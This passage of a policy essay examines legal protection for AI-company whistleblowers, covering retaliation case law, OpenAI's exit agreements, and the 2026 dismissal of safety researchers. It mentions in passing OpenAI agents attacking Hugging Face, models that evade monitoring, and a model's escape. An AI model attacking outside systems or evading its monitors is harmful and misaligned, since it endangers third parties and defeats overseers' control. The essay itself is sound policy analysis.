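The government also treats some information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private person worked it out. In 1979 it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. If an AI model produced a plausible weapon design, the researcher who discovered it might be holding a government secret.

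### Safety evidence marked "confidential"

If a company marks every failed safety test "confidential," an employee who reveals the results may break her contract, even though the label does not make them a trade secret.

An executive order forbids government officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and employees can challenge a classification without revealing the secret. Companies have no general equivalent, and an employee who thinks a confidentiality label is unjustified usually has to raise the issue with the people who applied it.

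The company may have a legitimate reason for some of the secrecy. A full test report could show a competitor how the model works or show a hacker how to attack it. That would justify withholding the exact prompts and technical measurements, but it is a poor reason for hiding the failure itself. Justice Stevens's test for private agreements would be useful here. Under that test, a restriction must be necessary to protect a legitimate interest, and the public interest must not outweigh that interest. A judge who applied it might let the researcher tell a regulator about the failure but order her to keep the method of attack secret. However, she would have to decide whether to speak before knowing what the judge would allow, because the judge would rule only after the company had sued her.

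## Employment terms and retaliation

A company can punish an employee for speaking by dismissing her, which is usually much quicker and cheaper than suing her. Former OpenAI employees say the company has dismissed people for raising concerns about safety or security. OpenAI says it dismissed them for other reasons, mostly for mishandling confidential information. Outsiders have had little evidence for deciding between the two accounts.

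### What an employee has to prove

To win a retaliation claim, an employee must usually show that she made a protected report, that her employer knew about it, that the employer harmed her, and that the report was a cause of the harm.

Even if a law protects the researcher in the worked example, she may have trouble proving the second element, that the company knew about her report. If her managers learned only from her lawyer, after they dismissed her, that she had told a congressional office about the model, they cannot have dismissed her for it. The better an anonymous reporting channel hides her name, the harder it is to prove that the company knew.

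A company cannot always avoid liability for firing an employee by having an uninformed executive make the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital executive fired an Army reservist after relying on accusations from supervisors who resented his military service. The executive did not share their hostility, but the Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable.

Retaliation can fall short of dismissal. Sheila White, a railway forklift operator, complained of sexual harassment, and her employer moved her to dirtier work and later suspended her for 37 days without pay, though it eventually gave her the missing wages. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a discrimination case, the Supreme Court asked whether the employer's actions might have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining, and upheld her claim. At an AI company, taking a researcher off a project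 or cutting her computing budget might well meet that test.

Timing is often the only evidence that an employer acted because of a report, and it can be weak. The Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that an employer may go ahead with a transfer it was already considering when it learns of a complaint. It also thought that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection at all. A gap of one month, as in the worked example, is much more suspicious, but the company might have emails showing it had planned the dismissal before the report. Even under the contributing-factor test, the employee needs some evidence of a connection.

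### When an employee really has broken the rules

A company may normally dismiss someone for revealing its secrets. The difficult cases are those in which an employee warns of a safety problem by revealing a secret.

In 2003, US air marshal Robert MacLean learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels, shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and the agency dropped the plan after members of Congress objected. Three years later, it dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information. The reason for his dismissal was undisputed, so the case depended on whether the 1978 civil service law protected the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that it did, because the agency's regulations had prohibited the disclosure but no statute had. An AI company's researcher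 who told a reporter about a dangerous model could not rely on that law.

In other cases the breach is separate from the warning. Suppose a researcher reports a danger to her manager in March, and in April the company finds that she has copied confidential files to her own laptop. The company may have a good reason to dismiss her, or it may have searched her laptop because of the report. It would help to know when the search began, whether the company searched anyone else's laptop, and what it did to colleagues who had copied files but had not reported a concern. The company has nearly all of this evidence, and she may see it only if she sues.

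### What each employer can take away

One government decision could end the career of a contractor employee on secret projects. William Greene was the general manager of an engineering firm that worked mainly for the armed services. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secrets over alleged Communist associations, and the firm had to let him go. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 when he found work as an architectural draftsman. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) because neither Congress nor the President had authorized a procedure that kept him from confronting his accusers.

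The courts later became more reluctant to intervene. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. An employee who lost a clearance for reporting a concern therefore had great difficulty getting an independent review of whether the stated reason was true. The 2018 law for intelligence contractors now prohibits such reprisals.

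No single decision can shut an AI researcher out of the field, though she has other things to lose. If OpenAI dismisses her, Anthropic or Google can still hire her, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

An employee's largest financial stake in her job is often equity, shares or similar rights in the company. Equity typically *vests*, meaning the employee earns it, over several years. Someone who is dismissed normally loses whatever has not vested, which could easily be worth more than her salary. Even vested equity in a private company can be hard to turn into money, because employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

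A safety researcher who loses her job also loses access to unreleased models and the computing power she needs to study them. If she has reported that a model evades monitoring, she can no longer check whether her former colleagues have fixed the problem. She may need a reference from the managers she accused, and the field is small enough that an informal warning about her could spread quickly.

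The most urgent problem for some employees is immigration status. A researcher on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled employees, generally has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. A retaliation claim would take much longer to resolve.

Most of a contractor employee's losses came from the government, which had at least some duty to explain its actions and could face political pressure. An AI company controls most of what its employee could lose, investigates her conduct, and decides whether she broke its rules.

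### At-will employment and private arbitration

An at-will employer can dismiss someone without a good reason, but giving a false reason can be evidence against the employer. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer an unlawful motive from an employer's false explanation. Companies have some reason to say little when they dismiss people, since a vague explanation is hard to disprove.

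A dismissed researcher might not get a jury anyway. Many American employers require new employees to agree to *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker, usually a lawyer or retired judge, resolves disputes instead of a court. Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, and California requires an employer that insists on it to pay the costs that a court would not have charged. But hearings are private and the loser has very limited rights to appeal. The Ninth Circuit's decision about Newsham and Lockheed is public. If she had been required to arbitrate, later employees might have learned nothing from her case.

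California has had little success in restricting arbitration agreements. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit struck down a state law that discouraged employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, because federal law favors arbitration. An employee suing under SB 53 might therefore have to bring her claim to an arbitrator. Sayidali and colleagues praise the federal AI whistleblower proposals for barring arbitration clauses, which they say companies use "to keep disputes out of view." Congress can bar them more easily than California because it can make exceptions to its own law.

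### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. According to Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in *Vox*, it also forbade them to say that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Other documents let the company exclude former employees from the sales at which they could turn their equity into cash. Departing staff had up to 60 days to sign a release of claims, but in some cases OpenAI sent long, complicated documents that expired after seven days.

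OpenAI was unusual in threatening to take back vested equity, which was pay that employees had already earned. Companies often offer departing employees extra pay in exchange for their silence, but someone who turns down such an offer is no worse off than before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose his vested equity, which Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million and which he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

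OpenAI backed down within days of the first *Vox* article. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but *Vox* then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may not have read that part closely, but that would not have helped an employee who believed the threat. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

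Kokotajlo kept his equity, but not because of a whistleblower law. An exit agreement doesn't fit the usual elements of retaliation because the employee has not yet reported anything when the company asks her to sign. The threat of losing equity is also most effective when it is kept secret. People who signed could not easily warn those who left later, which may be why the terms lasted until someone was willing to give up a fortune to talk about them.

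Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to Altman about the discrepancy between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's conduct. They asked about the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. It told former employees that they were free to raise safety concerns.

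### What the companies promise in their own policies

When the "Right to Warn" signers asked for better protection in June 2024, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That October, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation against employees who report in good faith and says they may also go to government agencies.

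Anthropic made a more specific commitment the same month in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Staff could anonymously report failures to follow the policy. Anthropic also promised that its non-disparagement terms would not discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly or stop them from disclosing that the terms existed. The company has since revised the policy, so an employee should check the current wording. Google relies on a general code of conduct that bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations.

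These promises help an employee mainly if she can enforce them. A court may treat a clear written policy as part of the employment contract, but companies often state in the same documents that employment remains at will. SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel is stronger because a large developer cannot withdraw it.

A channel can also fail without retaliation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats that discusses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The lawmakers, citing the *New York Times*, write that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Those employees needed someone with the authority to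 delay a release, which an anonymous hotline would not have given them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

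Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* collects Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with the board. The human resources department gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty. He says he was then told that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning."

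OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first, and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. The company considered the document confidential. He recalled that the passage OpenAI objected to was about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

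That July, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident, and told the board about it, before he joined.

If Aschenbrenner remembers the remark correctly, it is unusually good evidence of causation. It suggests that OpenAI would only have warned him about the document if he had not also written the memo. Under the contributing-factor test, that is enough even when the employee did something else wrong. But OpenAI denies the connection, and Mowshowitz drew his conclusion only on the condition that Aschenbrenner's statements were true.

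Even if he had proved the cause, he might still have lost a case, because he was warning about theft by spies, and weak security at a private company often breaks no law. SB 53 did not exist yet. Senator Grassley's bill would directly cover a warning like his.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the product as an "adult mode." OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. Sayidali and colleagues report that she flatly denies the accusation.

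The case differs from Aschenbrenner's because the alleged misconduct had no obvious connection to her warnings. If a male colleague made a genuine complaint, the company had to take it seriously, whatever she thought of the product. A rule that protected every executive from discipline once she had opposed a launch would be a bad one.

On the other hand, a few weeks is a short interval, and an accusation about personal conduct can discredit an employee without the company having to discuss her objections. It would help most to know when the man complained, who investigated, and what OpenAI had done about similar complaints against executives who supported the launch. None of this appears to be public, so outsiders have no good basis for taking either side. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but they concede that almost nobody could prove it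 was retaliation.

Her concerns might have qualified as a protected report if she had told a supervisor that the product would violate a law protecting children. California's general whistleblower law would not have covered her if she thought the product was legal but unwise.

### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety organization, to examine its records of the attack.

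OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three replied on October 8 with a joint letter to the company's safety committees and separate posts. They describe being given quite different reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
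|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

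Korbak said the company gave him his reason only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

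These statements are consistent with one another, but they don't mention any document, message or date. A company might have good reasons to withhold these details, such as protecting the secret or the privacy of the people it dismissed, but without the details the researchers have very little to rebut.

More detail came out later in October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had allegedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert and the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position might reasonably have become stricter about secrets.

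The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. People use them to hide wrongdoing, but security-conscious people also use them for ordinary conversations. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets.

The two sides may not disagree much about what happened. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni shared edited materials with outsiders, and that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They "believe" they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. OpenAI says its policies are clear. If the rules were unsettled, punishing people for guessing wrong seems harsh, though at-will employment allows it. If Balesni's managers had approved what he shared, the company's explanation would be much harder to accept.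 Written approvals would help settle this, but neither side has published any.

The researchers also deny leaking a story to *The Information* in September about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak.

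### Whether the law would protect the three

Their most serious legal difficulty is whether any law protects their disclosures, a question that comes before causation. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says he knows of no law that covers disclosures to private safety organizations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. On this view, OpenAI could have admitted that it dismissed Korbak for talking to METR and still have broken no whistleblower law.

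The researchers would do better to rely on what they said inside the company. Balesni says he talked with executives and board members about the need to keep AI models monitorable. If he or the others told a manager that OpenAI was violating its published safety framework, California's general whistleblower law might protect that report, even if reporting violations was part of their jobs. They would then have to show that the report contributed to the dismissals. Their letter doesn't describe such a report.

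The same California law also applies if an employer retaliates because it thinks an employee *may* disclose a violation to the government. The state's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena the same week as the dismissals, so a lawyer would ask whether the company feared what these employees might tell him. Nothing public indicates that it did.

Some advocates think the legal distinction misses the larger problem. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. All three help AI whistleblowers and openly take their side. They fairly criticize the company's timing, but a company can consistently give METR access to its records while forbidding employees to send material to outsiders on their own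 initiative. It does need to tell employees what they may and may not share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do this, and the research leader wrote in the memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

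On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin gives the deadline for a reply as November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

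### How many AI workers keep quiet

Dismissals directly affect few people, but they may discourage many others from reporting concerns. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they "could be next, without being told why." A survey published in October 2026 seems to support her, although it is weaker evidence than its headline suggests.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports survey results from Movchan Agency, which published them on its own blog. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82 percent said they had kept a safety, capability or accuracy concern to themselves in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

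The headline figure combines very different kinds of silence. It would count both an engineer who didn't want to tell her boss that a chatbot's sales figures were wrong and one who kept quiet about a model that could help make a weapon, even if it had happened only once in her career. Without a comparable figure for banks or hospitals, it is hard to tell whether AI workers are unusually reluctant to speak up, because people in every industry sometimes keep concerns to themselves.

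"AI workers" is also a much broader group than employees of frontier companies, and a survey like this can easily attract people who already have complaints. In this one, 72 percent said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability, which could reflect worry across the industry or only among the respondents.

Among the reasons people gave, fear of losing equity was almost as common as fear of being blacklisted, which suggests that OpenAI's reversal in 2024 did not remove the financial pressure. A law that compensated dismissed employees for lost pay but not for unvested equity would leave out much of what these workers said they feared losing. Blacklisting is harder to remedy, because an employee may never learn why another company did not call her back.

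## Does the NSA precedent support protecting AI employees?

AI workers who keep quiet out of fear have something in common with the NSA insiders of the 1970s and 1980s. Whether that is a good reason to protect them by law depends on an argument with several steps:

1. Fellwock and Newsham knew about serious matters that outsiders could not see.
2. Officials who heard such reports did too little about them.
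3. The insiders paid a price that the law neither prevented nor repaired.
4. Employees of frontier AI companies are in a similar position in the ways that matter.
5. Legal protection brings out more useful warnings, at an acceptable cost to legitimate secrecy.

The conclusion is that the law should protect AI employees who report danger.

Nobody appears to have published this argument, so the version here is a reconstruction. The closest work is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Three of its cases involve the NSA, but the earliest of the 30 dates from 1978, six years after Fellwock's interview. The paper also pools the NSA cases with others from industries such as energy, and doesn't discuss what intelligence work has in common with AI.

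### Whether the insiders knew anything important

Fellwock is the easier insider to criticize because he was wrong about Soviet codes and a dying cosmonaut. If insiders are this unreliable, protecting them might mostly help spread mistakes.

But Fellwock and Newsham were much more accurate about their own work. Campbell wrote in 2000 that there was "no room for doubt about the substance" of what Newsham had revealed. That is fair about ECHELON's existence, but too strong if it includes the Thurmond call, which nobody has confirmed.

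An AI researcher would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. She might know exactly what a model did in her tests but be guessing about what the executives knew. Someone should therefore check her report before it reaches the public, as the Church Committee did when it sent staff to Puerto Rico after Bamford's tip, but the chance that she is wrong doesn't justify letting her company fire her.

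### Whether officials did too little

The Pentagon's auditors responded to Newsham with several audits, and the House intelligence committee later subpoenaed witnesses. Fellwock apparently went straight to a magazine, so the claim that officials did too little rests on Newsham's experience alone.

It is still a reasonable claim about her, since the audits left out Lockheed's timekeeping and the committee never reported on the surveillance.

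A bigger problem is that official inaction doesn't show a need for employment protection. If Lockheed had kept Newsham on, the committee would have been no more likely to investigate the call. In a study of national whistleblower laws, the Government Accountability Project and International Bar Association stress that strong legal rights are only a first step, because courts and agencies have to make them work. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker also cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower office has had only 30 to 50 people to review tens of thousands of tips a year. Newsham's experience with Congress therefore supports hiring more investigators at least as strongly as it supports banning retaliation.

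### What speaking up costs

Fellwock had no employer to punish him, and the government never charged him. Newsham lost her job, but nobody has established why. Lockheed's counterclaims are the clearest harm she suffered for reporting.

Larger samples are a better guide to what usually happens. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, as Newsham did. In more than a third of cases, the employees said their company had fired them, and in only 21 percent of cases they reported no retaliation.

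Those figures come from the employees' own lawsuits, so the researchers also compared public records for the whistleblowers and similar colleagues at the same companies. Over the following ten years, the whistleblowers' annual incomes, estimated from their neighborhoods, were about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than their colleagues'. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble. They estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, which would offset much of the loss for many people.

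Newsham's account of divorce and serious illness is therefore probably far from typical. But an AI researcher who reported a danger that cost the government no money would receive no such reward to offset her losses.

### How similar AI employees are

An AI researcher who reveals her company's secrets usually risks a lawsuit rather than prison, and a competitor can hire her if she loses her job. She is also much more likely to get attention. The national press ignored Newsham in 1988, whereas the *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers almost immediately. A skeptic could conclude that AI employees already have much of what Newsham lacked.

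Press interest helps the public hear a warning, but it doesn't support the whistleblower financially. Private contracts can also be a serious obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that companies can neutralize whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign.

A more important difference for the argument is that Fellwock and Newsham described things that were already happening, which an investigator with access could have checked. An AI employee may be warning about what a model might do after its release. Such a warning is harder to confirm or rule out, and the NSA cases offer little guidance on how to handle it. They are a closer match for an employee who reports a past event, such as a model's escape or a test that the company skipped.

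The resemblance would be much stronger if the government took over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It notes that nobody has tested whether statutory whistleblower protections extend to an organization's internal channels for dissent. If an intelligence agency ran the project, its contractors' employees could also fall under the exceptions to the contractor laws, leaving AI researchers in nearly the same position as Newsham at Menwith Hill.

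### Whether protection works

Neither Fellwock nor Newsham had effective legal protection, so their cases cannot show what it would have changed, and the claim that protection works has to rest on other evidence. The two cases also can't be used to estimate how often insiders are right, because employees who kept quiet, whose managers fixed the problem, or whose complaints were baseless are much less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge a similar problem with their own sample, which contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded.

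The most relevant evidence is about workplace injuries. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (2022), the economists Johnson, Schwab and Koval studied the court-made rule behind California's *Tameny* claims, which forbids dismissals that violate public policy. Only California had the rule in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, they could compare changes in injury rates in states that had just adopted it with changes elsewhere.

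Injury rates fell by 11 to 13 percent. The drop appeared by the year after adoption and lasted at least five years, while fatal injuries outside work showed no such change. In the most detailed version of the analysis, the safety violations that inspectors found were also 13.5 percent less severe, which suggests that employers had removed hazards.

Statutes had weaker and less consistent effects. They reduced injuries more where employees could win punitive damages, so a law with small penalties may achieve very little. The court-made rule also protected people who claimed compensation for injuries, so some of the improvement may have come from those claims instead of whistleblowing.

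Other research suggests that protection encourages valid complaints, not just baseless ones. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial harm of losing a job. Workers filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely.

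Studies of fraud mostly test rewards, but they support the same conclusion. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent longer investigating them and joined a larger share, and more of them ended in settlements. Employees were no less likely to report the problem inside the company first, although employers often fear that government payments for tips will discourage this.

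Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* describes Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's study of the SEC's whistleblower reward program, which began after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. They compared companies new to this kind of law with companies already subject to similar state laws. The program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the calculation. A separate analysis by Lee, summarized in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, found a reduction of about 7 percent. Both analyses inferred fraud from warning signs in company accounts, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

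The most worrying result comes from a laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), where protection led people to report more misbehavior, but some of the extra claims had no merit. As a result, prosecutors had less incentive to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect protection was meant to have.

The studies of real workplaces partly address this concern, but they involved invoices, accounts and physical hazards, where investigators usually had rules to check a report against. An official who is told that an AI model is dangerous, though it breaks no law, has much less to check the warning against. The evidence that protection works is therefore weaker for warnings about lawful dangers, which are the main reason advocates want a new AI law, than for reports of lawbreaking.

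The drawbacks of protection are also uncertain. Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, in *Protected but Punished?*, found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when whistleblower protection becomes stronger, largely because of secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements, so employees might pay for some of their own protection. None of these studies set out to measure how many legitimate secrets companies lost, so the claim that the loss of secrecy is acceptable remains mostly a judgment.

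### Protecting warnings to the public

Some advocates want to protect employees no matter whom they warn. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law punishes workers for choosing the wrong audience, even when what they say deserves protection. Newsham's experience supports this argument, because she took her surveillance complaint to the proper committee and the public learned nothing from it.

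There is also some evidence that protecting public speech makes workplaces safer. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, compared workplaces of the same company in different states. It found that injuries fell where states adopted anti-SLAPP laws, the kind of statute at issue in Newsham's appeal, especially where those laws were strong. But these laws don't stop employers from firing anyone, so the study is limited evidence of what broader protection would do.

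The main objection to protecting public warnings is that an official who receives too much detail about a dangerous model can keep it secret, but nobody can take back what a newspaper has published. Protecting public warnings only after officials have failed to act, as the EU directive does, would reduce this risk. It would also fit how whistleblowers tend to behave. A journalist who covered the Snowden documents writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they often approach the press only as a last resort, usually after raising the problem more than once.

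### Protecting reports to government only

A narrower law would protect reports to officials, and perhaps to managers, but not disclosures to the public. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a 2025 paper supporting Senator Grassley's bill, says the bill would let employees share trade secrets with oversight bodies without breaking their contracts, but not with the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a clear reporting process can hold companies accountable while limiting the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of sensitive information.

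This is probably the best compromise on secrecy, but it depends heavily on who receives the report. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI safety might seem well placed to assess a technical warning. But in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. An employee whose warning embarrassed the administration might reasonably worry about where it would end up. Resources are also a problem. Michael Atkinson, a former inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, warned in 2021 that spending on AI development far exceeded spending on oversight (Atkinson, in *AI Weapons Need Human Safeguards*).

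Beri and Baker propose a dedicated office that would accept anonymous tips, advise employees who are unsure whether to report, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent because AI researchers may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. These payments could work well for reports of violations, but a company that creates a danger without breaking the law pays no penalty, so an employee who reported it would receive no payment.

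### Relying on auditors and evaluators

The Trump administration prefers to have outsiders check the companies. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

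Outside evaluators can examine a company regularly, without waiting for an employee to risk her career, and they may know more about AI than a congressional aide does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

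But the accord leaves open who checks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole, and another auditor argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both work for firms that could gain business from stricter rules, but they have a point, because companies that can choose any auditor have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

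Even a good auditor can miss what a company hides. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied companies that came under much closer scrutiny after their former accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. They estimated that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, even though large public companies have outside auditors. Koch and his co-authors complain that the accord lets an AI company share what it wants and hide the rest. They also say that OpenAI kept one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, which is a good reason to use outside investigators as well as to distrust the company.

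Auditors and insiders are more useful together. The Pentagon's auditors examined the "icebox" because Newsham had told them about it. Someone auditing an AI company would benefit from an employee who could say which test results to ask for. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives that employee no legal protection if she tells the auditor something the company wants to hide. Existing whistleblower laws apparently don't protect her either, which is a serious problem for a policy that relies on private auditors.

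### The security case for strict secrecy

Some people want to restrict disclosure further because a company cannot get a model back once someone has stolen a copy. Each official or auditor who receives technical details is another person a spy could target. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early warning system for dangerous AI abilities, reports that companies worry about poor security at the organizations that would receive their information. It adds that even checking a warning can be risky, since a person who prompts a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them.

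The risk of theft is a strong argument for protecting technical details, but most warnings don't require them. Some of the most valuable warnings, like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI, are about weak security, and a rule that discouraged them would make theft easier.

The NSA's history weakens the case for strict secrecy. Its secrecy rules helped hide the Shamrock program from the public for decades but did not stop Fellwock from talking to *Ramparts*.

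### What would change the argument

Supporters of each policy could learn from events at AI companies over the next few years.

| Policy | Evidence in its favor | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect public warnings | Officials ignore a specific warning that proves correct | A protected disclosure helps someone copy a dangerous capability |
| Protect reports to government only | Officials confirm reports and get companies to fix the problems | Baseless reports overwhelm the office, or companies identify and punish people who use it |
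| Rely on auditors and evaluators | They find and publish serious problems that companies had not disclosed | Employees reveal problems that auditors missed or never saw |
| Strict secrecy | A thief uses information from a whistleblower's report | A thief exploits a weakness that employees were afraid to report |

California's figures on employee reports under SB 53, due from 2027, will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the companies are handling risks well, that few employees qualify for protection, or that those who qualify are still afraid to report.
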